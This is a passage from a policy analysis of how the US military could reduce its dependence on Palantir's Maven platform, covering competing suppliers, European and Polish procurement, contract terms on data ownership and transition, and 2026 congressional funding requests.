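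Most of this competition is for new work, which is easier to win than work Palantir already does. The smaller companies were responding to demand for alternatives to Anthropic, so they are better evidence that the Pentagon can replace a model than that it can replace Maven. Anduril is a more plausible competitor, but it also works with Palantir as a supplier on TITAN, and its contract does not show that it could take over Maven's data and workflows.

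European governments face the same problem with less influence over the company. On November 16, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported that several defense ministries are trying to become less dependent on Palantir and other American technology. Two weeks later, Poland signed a contract for Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the contract's value at $300 million. Poland may have judged that it needed a working system sooner than a European company could supply one.

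The Pentagon could also use contract terms to reduce its dependence without changing suppliers. In his January memo, Hegseth already demanded interfaces that let another company connect its product. Palantir's software is fairly open in this respect. In March 2026 the company described how Maven could take in detections from another company's AI system and let Palantir's agents analyze them.

Such interfaces make it easier to add a product to Maven, but a customer needs more than that to leave. In the navy example, a contract that guaranteed only the return of the data would give the navy three databases it already had. To move to another company's software, the navy would also need the definitions of ships and bases, the rules behind the reroute action and the list of who may use that action, all in a form the new software could read. The contract should specify who owns these parts, because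 the customer's staff and Palantir's engineers may have built them together.

With the same invented numbers, if such terms cut the cost of rebuilding the platform from $150 million to $100 million and the time from 24 months to nine, the value of the platform owner's threat falls from $630 million to $280 million. If the contract also requires the owner to keep the old system running until the new one works, the monthly loss disappears and the threat is worth $100 million. The right to keep the old system during the change is therefore worth more in this example than the open interfaces that make leaving cheaper. It is also easier to write into a contract, though the government would have to pay for both systems during the change.

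The government could get these terms most easily before it signs or renews a contract, while it can still credibly choose another supplier. Making Maven a program of record could help, because a long-term program gives officials a reason to plan for the next supplier. But it could also make them less inclined to look for one, since funding will arrive every year.

Building a replacement inside the government would avoid the ownership problem, but MARS shows how long that can take. Toh and Mullins's more limited proposal, to start with the systems that hold the data, seems more realistic. If the government controlled the descriptions of its own objects and the permissions attached to them, it could let Palantir and its competitors build applications on top. Replacing an application would still take work, but much less than replacing everything at once.

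Congress had two relevant funding requests from the Pentagon in 2026. One, called AI Arsenal, would pay for secure data centers that the government owns and contractors operate. Mazol described it as a way to get enough computing power for classified work. It would make the Pentagon less dependent on cloud companies' buildings and machines, but Maven could run in a government data center and still belong to Palantir. The other would provide $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes, increasing the military's investment in the platform. Congress could attach conditions to that money, such as a tested plan for moving Maven's data and workflows to another supplier.
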